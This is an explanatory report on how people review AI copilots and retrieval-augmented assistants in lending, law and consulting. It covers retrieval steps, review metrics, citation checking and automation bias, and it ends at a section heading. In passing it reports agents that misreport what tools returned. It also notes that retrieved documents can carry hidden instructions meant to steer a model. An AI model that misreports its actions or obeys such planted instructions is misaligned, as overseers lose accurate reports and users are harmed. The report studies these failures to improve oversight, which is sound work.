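# Human review of copilots and retrieval-augmented assistants in business decisions

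## What are copilots and retrieval-augmented assistants, and where do people review them?

A copilot is an AI assistant inside work software that drafts, summarises, recommends or acts for an employee. Most copilots run on a large language model, a program that writes text piece by piece from patterns it learned in training. A retrieval-augmented assistant searches a collection of documents, such as a company's contracts or policy manuals, and writes its answer from the passages it finds, usually with citations. Companies use these assistants for decisions that seriously affect a person or firm, such as whether to approve a loan, hire an applicant, pay an insurance claim or sign a large contract. The assistants make mistakes, so companies ask an employee, called the reviewer, to check the output. The reviewer is often the person who asked the assistant for help.

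Finance is well ahead of the wider economy in using AI. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 81% of 352 financial firms were adopting AI at some level, and 52% were adopting agents (assistants that use software tools to carry out several steps). Across all industries, ONS, the UK's statistics office, put AI use at about 35% of firms with ten or more employees in June 2026. In DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, a British government survey published in 2026 and based on interviews from early 2025, 84% of firms using AI reported at least some human input or checking, 67% reported significant checking, and 2% reported none. These figures don't measure how many errors the checking finds.

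### How a retrieval-augmented assistant writes an answer

A consumer lender might use an assistant that reads an applicant's file and the lending policy, recommends granting or declining the loan, and can then send the letter. In this example, an applicant earns £3,000 a month and would owe £1,260 a month in repayments once the new loan starts, which is 42% of income. Section 4.1 of the policy sets a ceiling of 40%, but Section 4.2 lets loan officers leave out any debt that ends within three months. The applicant has a car loan at £180 a month with two payments left. Without that loan, repayments are £1,080 a month, or 36% of income. If nothing else counts against the application, the policy supports granting the loan, but the assistant recommends declining it.

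A language model's knowledge stops growing when its training ends, and that training did not include this applicant's file. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* that a model short of knowledge tends to invent an answer, and that even when it is right, it cannot point to the passage that supports it. Further training on the missing documents is often impossible because the vendor keeps the model's parameters private. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) changes the model's input without changing the model. Kim et al. (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, divide RAG into an indexing phase, which happens before anyone asks a question, and a generation phase, which runs for every question.

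**Splitting and indexing.** Software cuts the documents into chunks. The simplest method cuts after a fixed number of tokens (the word fragments that models process), with some overlap between chunks. Tang and colleagues note that this can split a passage in the middle of an idea. In the lender's policy, a cut could separate the ceiling from its exception. A second model then converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and a database stores the vectors. Some newer systems process the entire document before forming each chunk's vector, so the vector also reflects some of the surrounding text. Either way, the system sets the chunk boundaries before anyone asks a question.

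**Matching the question.** The loan officer asks whether the applicant meets the affordability rules. The system may rewrite the question or break it into parts, and then converts it into a vector *q* as well. In the standard design it scores each chunk's vector *d* by the inner product of the two:

score(*q*, *d*) = *q*₁*d*₁ + *q*₂*d*₂ + … + *q*ₙ*d*ₙ

The system retrieves the highest-scoring chunks as candidates. Matching by meaning works well for paraphrases but less well for rare names and identifiers, so many systems also run a keyword search and merge the two rankings.

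**Ranking the passages.** This first search is fast but rough. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) describes vector similarity as a coarse proxy for relevance, which lets in passages that only touch on the subject. A slower, more accurate model can therefore reorder the candidates before the system keeps the best few. Section 4.1, which is all about affordability, ranks near the top. Section 4.2 covers debts close to their final payment and might rank sixth, so a system that keeps five passages would drop it.

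**Filling the prompt and writing.** The system puts the remaining passages and the officer's question into the prompt, which is the text the model receives. It leaves out the rest because models use the material less effectively as the prompt gets longer. The model then writes an answer with citations. Here, it recommends declining because repayments would reach 42% of income (bank statements) and the ceiling is 40% (Section 4.1).

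Both citations are accurate, but the recommendation is wrong. The model may never have received Section 4.2, or it may have received the section and failed to use it. Tang and colleagues point out that a score based only on the final answer doesn't distinguish between these two faults. The lender would fix the first in the search and the second in the model or its instructions. Kim et al. regard retrieval as the main decision-making step in the system because it determines which parts of the collection the model can use.

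### From answering to acting

In the sequence just described, a designer fixed the order of the steps, whereas in an agent the model chooses while running whether to search, what to search for, how often, and when to stop. Tang and colleagues treat this shift of control as the defining feature. An agent at the lender might read Section 4.1, find a cross-reference to exceptions, and search again. A system limited to one search could not recover from a poor first query. Letting the model choose takes more time and computing, and for simple questions a fixed sequence may be cheaper and more reliable.

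Tools let the assistant act as well as search. A tool is a software function that the model can call, such as one that looks up a credit record or sends a letter. The model writes the tool's name and inputs, and ordinary software runs the function and adds the result to the prompt for the next step. If the lender's assistant has a tool for sending letters, it can carry out its own recommendation.

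Agents can also fail in new ways. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes agents that call tools that do not exist, call real ones with the wrong details, or misreport what a tool returned. For example, an agent can send a sound refusal to the wrong applicant. Developers have mostly limited agents to a few steps before a person has to intervene, though ten steps are enough to refuse a loan. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) cites *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which drew on a survey of 306 practitioners and 20 case studies and found that 68% of production agents ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene.

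### Four places to check a loan refusal

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on separating prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. A person who checks one has not checked the others. At the lender, a loan officer could review a loan at any of these four points.

The officer can check the passages that the assistant retrieved, either before reading its output or alongside it. The missing Section 4.2 is easiest to notice at this point, but it is still hard to notice, because the officer has to know that the policy contains an exception or read the policy.

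The officer can check the recommendation, "decline, repayments at 42% of income", which is the check most people picture when they hear that a human makes the final decision. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), technology executive Tony Bader gives the example of a banker signing a loan decision. In his account, the signature identifies who was accountable, but much of the choosing came before it if the system ranked the options, summarised the evidence and presented one choice as the default.

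When the assistant is an agent, the reviewer also has a plan of action to check. The assistant might propose to record the refusal, draft the letter, send it and close the file. An officer who agrees with the refusal may still object to closing the file, because the applicant could have another document to send. Even after a plan is approved, the agent may not follow it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced software developers who assumed an agent would follow its plan, which saves effort but leaves the execution unchecked.

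Finally, the officer can check each action as it comes up, for example by confirming in a pop-up box that a letter should go to a particular applicant. This is the last chance to stop a letter that can't be recalled once sent, and it works well for catching errors in the action itself, such as a wrong address or attachment. It is poorly suited to catching an error in the debt calculation because the box may not show the calculation, so an officer can check every box carefully and still miss the mistake.

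The officer can therefore see causes by checking early, or what will actually happen by checking late. A lender that pays for only one check has to decide which kind of error would be worse.

### In the loop, on the loop, and in aggregate

Review also varies in timing. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each output or action before it takes effect, so the refusal letter isn't sent until the officer approves it. With a human on the loop, the system proceeds while a person monitors it and can step in. Letters go out automatically, and the officer watches a queue and can halt one. Writers do not use these terms uniformly. Mitchell and colleagues use "human in the loop" much more loosely, for almost any arrangement in which people give feedback, validate outputs, make decisions or label data.

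In both arrangements, people deal with cases as they happen. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls this real-time oversight and distinguishes it from systemic oversight, in which people study results over days or weeks and then retrain the system, redesign it or change the work around it. The paper also includes a compliance layer, in which staff enforce regulations and contracts.

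Aggregate review can find errors that no single file would reveal. Each refusal that ignores Section 4.2 looks sound by itself because its ceiling and citation are correct. A risk manager who compares a month of refusals might notice that applicants with nearly repaid debts are refused unusually often, and trace the pattern back to the index. Gaube and colleagues give fairness between groups as another thing to monitor across many decisions rather than one at a time. The drawback is that by the time the risk manager sees a pattern, the lender has already refused the applicants in it, and only reopening their files would help them.

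In real-time review, an officer on the loop must watch passively for long periods, which people do poorly, as Gaube and colleagues note. An officer in the loop has more to do but may tire of being asked. Gaube and colleagues concede that real-time oversight may not be feasible when many agents interact.

### The user is often the overseer

A copilot seldom has an overseer other than its user. Gaube and colleagues define "user" and "overseer" as roles that the same person can fill, and give the example of a radiologist who uses a diagnostic system, overrides it when it errs, and reports the pattern of errors to others. Mitchell and colleagues find the same overlap in agents, which ask their own users for permission as they go, "blurring the line between user and overseer".

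The loan officer wants the file finished, but must also judge whether the recommendation is right, approve each step, and foresee what could go wrong with it. The officer benefits from the assistant's speed, which checking would reduce, and Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward quick acceptance over scrutiny.

Adding a second overseer can leave neither one clearly responsible. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they tried their planning template on a hiring process with two designated overseers. A lender that assigns an officer and a team leader to each refusal would need to decide which of them reads the policy.

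### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that oversight, whose purpose they take to be reducing risk, is effective if and only if the person overseeing meets four conditions. To avert a risk reliably, the person needs causal power (some action open to them would avert the risk), epistemic access (they know about the risk and the action), self-control (they can carry the action through) and fitting intentions (they want to carry it through). Sterz and colleagues use "effective" and "meaningful" interchangeably.

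In an office, epistemic access takes both knowledge and information. The officer needs to know that the debt ceiling has exceptions and that assistants of this type can lose a passage. The lender supplies the information on the screen. A veteran who sees only "decline, 42%" cannot know that a car loan is about to end, while a trainee with the whole file open may not realise that it matters. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish between having the relevant cues available, noticing them, and interpreting them correctly.

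Reviewers also need enough time. An officer with forty seconds per application will not open the policy. Sterz and colleagues observe that time pressure can also leave a reviewer unable to act, in the extreme case where the option to override lasts only a moment. Agents make this worse because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, they generate intermediate steps and outputs faster than a user can meaningfully review them.

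The reviewer's judgment also has to be independent, which is difficult because a person who sees the machine's answer first tends to notice the evidence that agrees with it. An officer who has just read "decline", for example, tends to look for debts in the bank statements and find them. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant and becomes more likely to find the risk high. This effect is related to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking.

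Authority here means causal power, the ability to change the outcome. Sterz and colleagues exclude what they call pseudo-options, such as pressing a stop button that does not work or objecting in a workplace that ignores objections by default. If the officer clicks "disagree" but the software only files a comment and the letter still goes out, the officer is only an observer. Even officers with formal authority may let through refusals they doubt if they must justify every override in writing but need no justification for agreeing.

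Self-control and intentions concern the state of the person. Someone too exhausted or bored to keep paying attention lacks self-control, however conscientious they are. Intentions can go wrong without any malice when one person has two roles. Sterz and colleagues describe an HR manager who has to pick the best candidates and also guard against unfairness in the tool that ranks them. If the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite people whom the tool ranks lower, the two duties conflict. A loan officer paid by the number of completed files faces much the same conflict.

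Sterz and colleagues argue from concepts and earlier research, and did not test their four conditions in an experiment. They deliberately leave words like "sufficient" vague because a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different degrees of control. This makes the conditions more useful for showing that a review is inadequate than for confirming that it is adequate. They are still more detailed than most writing on the subject. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies on accountability for language models and found that authors commonly invoke human oversight without stating who reviews, what evidence they use, or what authority they have to overrule.

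An officer could have the knowledge, the file, the time, an open mind and the power to stop the letter, and still let it go out when it is wrong. Review is meaningful only if the reviewer changes wrong outcomes, and checking this requires counting how often reviewers do so.

### Catch rate, false alarms and approval rate

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection. The reviewer gathers cues until there is enough evidence to step in, and can err by missing a real problem or by reacting to a harmless case. The reviewer can then be measured by the catch rate, which is the share of wrong or harmful outputs they stop; the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless outputs they stop; and the approval rate, which is the share of all outputs they let through.

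Approval rate is the easiest measure to obtain, since the software logs every click, but you can learn very little from it alone. For example, two reviewers might each approve 97% of the same 1,000 requests, 20 of which are harmful. Both reject 30 requests, but Reviewer A's rejections include all 20 harmful ones and Reviewer B's include only 3.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Someone who approves everything |
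|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% | 100% |
| Harmful requests stopped, of 20 | 20 | 3 | 0 |
| Catch rate | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Harmless requests stopped, of 980 | 10 | 27 | 0 |
| False-alarm rate | 1.0% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Share of all verdicts that were right | 99.0% | 95.6% | 98.0% |

Reviewer B lets 17 harmful requests through but has the same approval rate as a reviewer who lets through none. Overall accuracy is also misleading. Because harmful requests are rare, someone who approves everything is right 98% of the time, more often than Reviewer B. Reviewer B still stops more harmful requests than chance would, since rejecting 30 requests at random would stop fewer than one harmful request on average.

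A little algebra shows why the approval rate is so uninformative. Let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. Then

approval rate = 1 − [*h* × *c* + (1 − *h*) × *f*]

With *h* at 2%, raising the catch rate from 0 to 100% lowers the approval rate by only two percentage points. A slight change in the false-alarm rate can therefore hide whether a reviewer catches every harmful request or none. A high approval rate isn't a bad sign in itself, since a perfect reviewer would approve exactly 97% of requests if 3% were harmful.

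Catch rate should also be read alongside the false alarm rate, because an officer who stops every letter has a catch rate of 100% but also holds up every correct letter. With the same information, a reviewer who becomes more suspicious will generally catch more errors but raise more false alarms. The right balance depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. At the lender, a false alarm delays a correct letter by an afternoon, while a miss refuses credit to somebody who qualified for it.

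Automatic filters that choose cases for human review involve the same trade-off. Chaturvedi and colleagues give the example of an answer that scores 0.75 because the reference documents support three of its four claims. The system sends this answer to a person if the threshold is 0.85, but not if it is 0.70. They see the choice of threshold as a decision about accountability as much as a technical one, and want the organisation to record its reasons.

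The catch rate cannot be calculated from the lender's log of clicks, because the log does not record which requests were harmful. Somebody has to establish that separately, either by re-examining a sample of the approved cases or by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the real outputs. A fair number of seeded errors is needed, because with only 20, each one a reviewer misses lowers the catch rate by five percentage points.

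## Can a reviewer tell from the citations whether an answer is right?

A citation lets the reviewer check a claim against its source passage. In the loan refusal, both cited passages support their claims, but the recommendation is still wrong.

By checking a citation, a reviewer learns only whether the cited passage supports the claim. The recommendation is right only if the passage is also in force and nothing else in the lender's documents changes the result. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) likewise argues that a real citation doesn't make a legal claim reliable, because the support also depends on matters such as the date, the jurisdiction and the status of the source. A cited answer can go wrong in at least six ways, and a reviewer who opens the citation can detect some of them much more easily than others.

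### Claims that the cited passage does not support

Suppose the assistant writes that the applicant missed a car payment in March and cites the bank statement. The officer opens the statement and finds the March payment. Citations make this kind of error easier to catch than any other, because the link leads directly to the evidence against the claim.

*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that write investment research, found that readers could not verify 10–20% of claims from the cited sources. One report gave February 2024 as the date when the UK's competition regulator closed an investigation into Amazon, but the regulator's page it cited gives the date as 3 November. Another report gave a correct figure of $35 billion for a takeover but linked to a web page that had never existed. A reader who tried that link might wrongly reject the figure.

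Citation accuracy varies a good deal between tools and with how it is defined. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) compares results from two benchmarks for agents that search the web and write long reports. On DRBench, a 2025 set of 100 doctoral-level research tasks, the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, which drew 100 tasks from real use of the search company Perplexity, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. Newer systems may well score higher.

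Even a low rate adds up over a long answer. If each claim has a probability *u* of lacking support, and the claims fail independently of each other, then an answer with *n* claims contains at least one unsupported claim with probability

1 − (1 − *u*)ⁿ

If errors are independent, the chance that an answer with ten claims contains at least one error is 46% at the best DRBench rate (*u* = 6%) and 92% at the worst (*u* = 22%). Errors probably cluster in the same answers, which would lower both numbers. Still, a reviewer who checks one of ten citations and finds it sound learns little about the other nine.

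A quick check of the citations can miss some unsupported claims. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts faulty legal citations into five kinds: the case does not exist, the name and the reference belong to different cases, the page number is wrong, the quotation is inaccurate, or the case does not support the point. A reviewer can catch the first two by looking up the reference, but has to read and understand the decision to catch the last. The loan officer would face the same problem if Section 4.1 limited "repayments on debts" and the assistant wrote "monthly outgoings", and so counted the rent. The officer could miss the difference even with both phrases on the screen.

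Liu and colleagues planted errors of all five kinds in legal texts and had AI agents with access to legal databases look for them. The agent running on GPT-5, a 2025 model, caught 84.4% of the errors overall, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. Its combined score for catching errors and avoiding false alarms implies that about three in five of its warnings were false. It took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt. The results suggest that proper checking takes far more than a click, but no human reviewers took part, so they don't show how well a lawyer would have done.

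### Old, conflicting and locked documents

Suppose the lender raised its ceiling from 40% to 45% last month, but the assistant's index still holds the old policy. The officer opens the assistant's citation to the old Section 4.1, finds the 40% ceiling, and becomes more confident in the wrong answer. Opening the citation reveals the error only if the page shows a date or version number and the officer knows, or thinks to ask, whether a later version exists.

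Legal research tools have made a similar error. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial tools in 2024, and an article on the legal research site LLRX, *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), goes through the study's examples. In one, the assistant Lexis+ AI presented a rule from the case *Arturo D.* as good law and cited the decision that had overruled it. A lawyer who opened that citation would have discovered the problem, but if the tool had cited *Arturo D.* itself, the lawyer would have read a decision that fully supported the answer.

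The examples remain more useful than the error rates. Magesh and colleagues found false or unsupported statements in 17–33% of answers, depending on the tool. The vendors disputed the findings and have since released newer products. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly while the field changes quickly, so each one covers particular tools on particular tasks at one point in time.

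Documents can also contradict each other while both are in force. The lender's policy might set the ceiling at 40% while a memo to branches allows 45% for existing customers. If the assistant cites only the policy, the officer who opens it sees no conflict. If it cites both, the officer can work out which one governs. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes that research agents link every key claim to specific evidence and record how the evidence bears on it, so that contradictions stay visible. An agent built this way could still show only the conflicts among documents it had found. (A retrieved document may also contain hidden instructions meant to steer the model, but that is an attack on the assistant, and checking whether a passage supports a claim won't reliably expose it.)

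Sometimes the reviewer can't open the source at all. The refusal might cite a credit report in a system that only the lender's fraud team can use. An officer who clicks the citation finds that the claim can't be checked, which is a good reason to hold the letter but doesn't show whether the claim is true. Similarly, Liu and colleagues note that people who represent themselves in American courts lack access to commercial legal databases, and that restricted access also held back their AI agents.

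Permissions can also cause trouble earlier, during the search. If the assistant searches only the documents the officer is allowed to open, it can't use a memo in a restricted folder. Every citation will still open and every passage will match, so checking them won't show the officer that the memo is missing.

### When the decisive document never reached the model

In the original loan example, the search ranked Section 4.2 sixth and kept only the top five passages, so it left that section out. The officer can't discover the omission by opening the citation to Section 4.1, unless that section mentions that exceptions exist. The officer would be better off if the model detected that something was missing and did not answer.

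In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested whether models do this when the right legal authority is absent. The test used 5,314 questions from CaseHOLD, a dataset built from American court opinions. Each question shows a passage that cites an earlier case and asks which of five holdings (statements of what a court decided) the passage cites it for. In 1,670 of them, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case. Demir also gave every question a sixth option, that none of the holdings was right.

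When none of the listed holdings was right, six text-generating models still chose one in 38–86% of questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest rate, at 37.8%, while Claude Haiku 5.5 chose wrongly in 81.1%. These are mostly small, cheap models, and Demir used a low reasoning setting for those that had one, so the strongest models might abstain more often. But these models were explicitly given the option to abstain, and the loan assistant was not. The loan assistant also had a correct, relevant passage, which makes the gap harder to notice than in a list of five wrong answers.

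A second model can help the reviewer decide which answers to doubt. Demir also tested decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Accepting Gemini's answer only when one of these models agreed cut wrong citations from 18.4% to 9.4% of questions. However, the share of questions sent to a person needlessly, when the correct holding was there, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. But for the loan, a second model given the same five passages would probably agree with the first, because those passages don't include Section 4.2.

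### Conditions that the answer leaves out

The model can also receive the right passage and leave out part of it. Suppose the exception for debts about to end were the last sentence of Section 4.1, and the assistant wrote only that the ceiling is 40%. Opening the citation would then help only if the officer read to the end of the section. Many people would stop at the sentence with the 40% in it, particularly if the software highlights it. In the lender's actual policy, the exception has its own section, so even an officer who reads all of Section 4.1 can miss it.

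Omissions are the hardest fault to catch because nothing in the answer shows that something is missing. A careful officer can look for unsupported claims by checking each sentence, but the refusal has no sentence about when the car loan ends. To catch that mistake, the officer has to think of a question independently, such as whether any of these debts is nearly repaid. How much of the policy an officer should read to find such questions depends on how much time and effort the checking takes.

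*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) treats errors as inherent in the technology and concentrates on showing the reviewer what a summary of witness testimony left out and which claims lack support. This approach is promising for summaries because they can be compared with the transcript. The lender's assistant, however, works from a whole collection. Software would have to find the missing exception before it could flag it, and the search has already failed to find it once.

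### How often people open citations

A citation can expose an error only if someone opens it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recruited 303 people online in March 2024 and had each put ten questions of their own to a chatbot. Depending on the group, the answers came with no citations, one, or five. Some participants got links relevant to the answer, while others got random links taken from earlier participants' questions. Everyone rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

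Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but trust was no higher with five citations than with one. People trusted answers with random links less than answers with relevant ones, but still more than answers with no links, so part of the added trust came from the presence of a link.

Of the 197 participants who saw citations, 83 (42%) checked at least one, but participants checked citations for only 193 of the 1,976 cited answers (just under 10%). When they checked a random citation, the boost in trust disappeared. Those answers averaged 7.55 for trust, against 7.73 for answers with no citation, and the difference was not statistically significant.

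The 10% figure is a generous measure of checking, because Ding and colleagues counted a check whenever a participant's mouse hovered over the citation number, which displayed the web address, even if the participant never opened the page. The answers also didn't come from the linked pages, even the relevant ones, because the chatbot wrote each answer first and the software then searched Google for matching pages. The study can't establish whether checking lowers trust or whether people who already doubt an answer are more likely to check.

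A smaller study of newer systems, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), found much the same. Twelve undergraduates put questions to nine assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and judged whether the answers were accurate. The instructions did not mention references. Hover and click rates for the references stayed below 25% on every platform. ChatGPT had the most activity, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Satisfaction was still mostly above 4 out of 5.

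Twelve students are too few to rank the nine systems, and Ouyang and Narechania accept that mouse movements are an incomplete measure of attention. But the students were judging accuracy, as a reviewer does, and they mostly did so without opening the sources. They seem to have relied on whether the answer sounded plausible. That works tolerably well for a question about why leaves change colour, where most people know roughly what a good answer sounds like, but badly for the loan, where a refusal at 42% against a ceiling of 40% sounds plausible even if it is wrong.

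Neither group had much to lose from a wrong answer. Loan officers and lawyers have a lot to lose, and they also know their subject, so they might check citations more often or be better at choosing which ones to open.

### Law students with a retrieval tool

The best evidence in favour of retrieval tools comes from a randomised trial with law students. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) compared work done with Vincent AI, with o1-preview and with no AI. Vincent AI is a legal assistant that retrieves from legal sources, and o1-preview is a general-purpose OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. Each student did six tasks, two under each condition, according to *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* (Needham, 2025). The tasks included drafting a contract, analysing a complaint and writing an email to a client.

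Both tools improved the quality of the work. They also raised productivity in five of the six tasks, with statistically significant gains of 50–130% in the published version. The trial's public registration, the AEA RCT Registry's *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024), defines productivity as the quality grade divided by the minutes spent. Law professors graded the work from 1 to 7, and the students reported their own minutes.

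Needham and the 2025 working paper both give 127 as the number of students in the trial. In *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*, Clio, which now sells Vincent, gives 137 for the published version. The working paper's productivity ranges were also somewhat different, at 38–115% for Vincent and 34–140% for o1-preview.

LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) reports the working paper's finding that, in four of the six tasks, Vincent raised overall quality by 8–15% and o1-preview by 10–28%. Most of the improvement was in clarity, organisation and professionalism. The evidence on accuracy was mixed for both tools.

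The 127 students each did two tasks under each condition, which gave roughly 250 pieces of work per condition. Work done with Vincent contained 3 invented facts or sources in total, compared with 11 in work done with o1-preview. Work done without AI contained about as many as work done with Vincent, and the published version also reports that Vincent did not add to the problem.

This result is encouraging for retrieval, and it concerns finished work, which is what a client or a court receives. But finished work contains only the inventions that remained after the students' checks, so the trial can't show whether there were only 3 because the tool rarely invented things or because the students checked well.

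The count also covers only invented facts. A student who missed an exception because Vincent missed it would lose marks for accuracy or analysis, but the mistake would not count among the 3. The gains from Vincent were least clear in those two grades. The researchers registered the trial in December 2024, about six weeks after it ended, and did not list invented facts among its outcomes, so the comparison of 3 with 11 deserves some caution.

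### Invented and misused sources in professional work

Lawyers who file false citations risk fines and their reputations, but some still don't open their sources. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about material that AI invented or distorted, including nonexistent cases, false quotations and repealed laws. It covers lawyers, people representing themselves, and a few experts and judges. According to Demir, the database held 2,203 matters in October 2026, and in 933 of them someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support, an error that a reviewer would miss by checking only that the authority exists.

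Newer models still produce false citations. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT models. The share of citations that were invented or mismatched fell from around 25% for early models to 1.23% for one released in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also put more citations in each document and drew on less famous cases, which take longer to verify. Lawyers caught with false citations have told courts they lacked the time to check.

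Time spent on a draft isn't necessarily spent checking its sources, as the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) shows. A defence lawyer with a 40-year career had a member of staff upload court documents to CoCounsel, the AI assistant of the legal database Westlaw, to draft an appeal brief. The lawyer then worked on the draft for six hours. The three citations that troubled the judges referred to real authorities, but the quotations were not real. The brief also claimed that the court had reversed a sentence increase in an earlier case, *United States v. Washington*, when it had upheld the increase.

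Opening *Washington* would have exposed that error, but the judges first became suspicious because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". They refused to pay the lawyer for the appeal, replaced him, and referred the matter for possible discipline. In their written opinion, they cited Magesh and colleagues to warn that tools from trusted legal suppliers need checking too.

A second professional who works on a document does not always check it. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports on a Delaware case in which three lawyers broke conduct rules over a brief with invented authorities. The judge fined two of them but not the local counsel, who had received the brief at the last minute and still took responsibility for its errors.

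In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a report worth about A$440,000 to Australia's employment department on the system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The report contained references to academic works that don't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, spotted the problem when he saw a colleague credited with a book he had never heard of, well outside her field. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of an OpenAI model, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations stood.

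These lists contain only the failures that somebody found. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put Charlotin's count at about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025. Ten months later the database held 939 matters from before 2026, so more than 200 of them were added after that count. The lists also give no error rate, because nobody knows how many filings drafted with AI were sound.

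A false citation is more likely to be discovered in court than in most places, because opposing lawyers and judges have reasons to look it up. Few people outside the lender would examine the loan refusal. The applicant gets a letter that accurately states repayments of 42% and a ceiling of 40%, but has no copy of Section 4.2.

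## How often do reviewers catch an assistant's wrong recommendations?

Because the applicant has no copy of the policy, the loan officer is probably the last person who could notice that the refusal is wrong. Few experiments have involved loan officers, but many researchers have given people wrong advice on questions with a known answer and counted how often the participants followed it. Results vary widely. Inexperienced radiologists reading mammograms got only about 20% of cases right when the advice was wrong, while radiologists in another experiment rejected about 70% of a language model's wrong diagnoses. How often reviewers catch errors depends a lot on how the assistant presents its answer and whether they have anything to check it against.

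### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the reviewer accepts wrong advice, as when the officer reads "decline" and sends the letter. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses something because the system did not flag it. An officer reading a file without the assistant might notice that two payslips name different employers, but might not look at the payslips if the assistant's summary raises no concerns. The loan refusal involves both, since the officer accepts a wrong recommendation and does not look for an exception that the assistant never mentioned.

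Most experiments measure errors of commission because they are easier to stage. A researcher only has to show people a wrong answer and see whether they repeat it. The published figures therefore provide little evidence about omissions, which may be the bigger problem when an assistant summarises long files.

Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, summarises older research from aviation, medicine and the military that explains automation bias in terms of attention, with people skipping their own check most often when they have a lot else to think about. Skipping it can be reasonable. If an assistant is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who checks every file will find nothing wrong in nineteen out of twenty, and each check takes time from other work.

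Anchoring is the pull of a first number or answer on a later judgment, and it doesn't require trust in the source. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, describes an experiment in which German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before choosing a criminal sentence and gave longer sentences after higher rolls. In another, estate agents valued houses after seeing asking prices that the researchers had altered. The prices swayed the agents as much as the undergraduates, but the students admitted it and the agents mostly denied it. An officer who distrusts the assistant can therefore still start from "42%, decline" and adjust too little.

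Fluent text probably makes both effects harder to resist. Older systems gave a score or sounded an alarm, whereas a language model explains its answer in good prose. Okumura adds that a model writes in the same confident tone on every subject, so the reviewer can't tell from the tone where it is likely to be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took fluency as a sign of accuracy.

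However, more convincing explanations don't always change decisions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a study by Martens and colleagues, who used a language model to turn technical explanations of predictions into short narratives. General users found the narratives more convincing in at least 90% of cases, but were no more likely to agree with the predictions.

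Models also tend to leave out caveats when someone asks for advice. Okumura gave business scenarios to four models from 2026. In each scenario, two things were correlated but the evidence could not show that one caused the other. When asked for an academic assessment, the models made this clear in 92–100% of responses, depending on the model, but when asked for practical advice, they did so in only 7–18%. Managers usually want practical advice, so they get few of the caveats that might have prompted a check.

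### The earlier baseline

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Consultants who used GPT-4 worked faster and produced better work on tasks that suited it. The researchers also deliberately chose a business problem that GPT-4 handled badly, and consultants who used the model were 19 percentage points less likely to solve it than those who worked without it.

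*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, where most formal review takes place. When the AI was more accurate than the person, the two together were usually less accurate than the AI alone.

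These results showed that an assistant can raise average quality and still mislead people when it is wrong. They did not show how much of the harm came from accepting bad advice and how much from rejecting good advice. Later experiments have separated the two more carefully, tested professionals in their own fields, and varied the explanation given with the answer.

### Doctors with deliberately flawed advice

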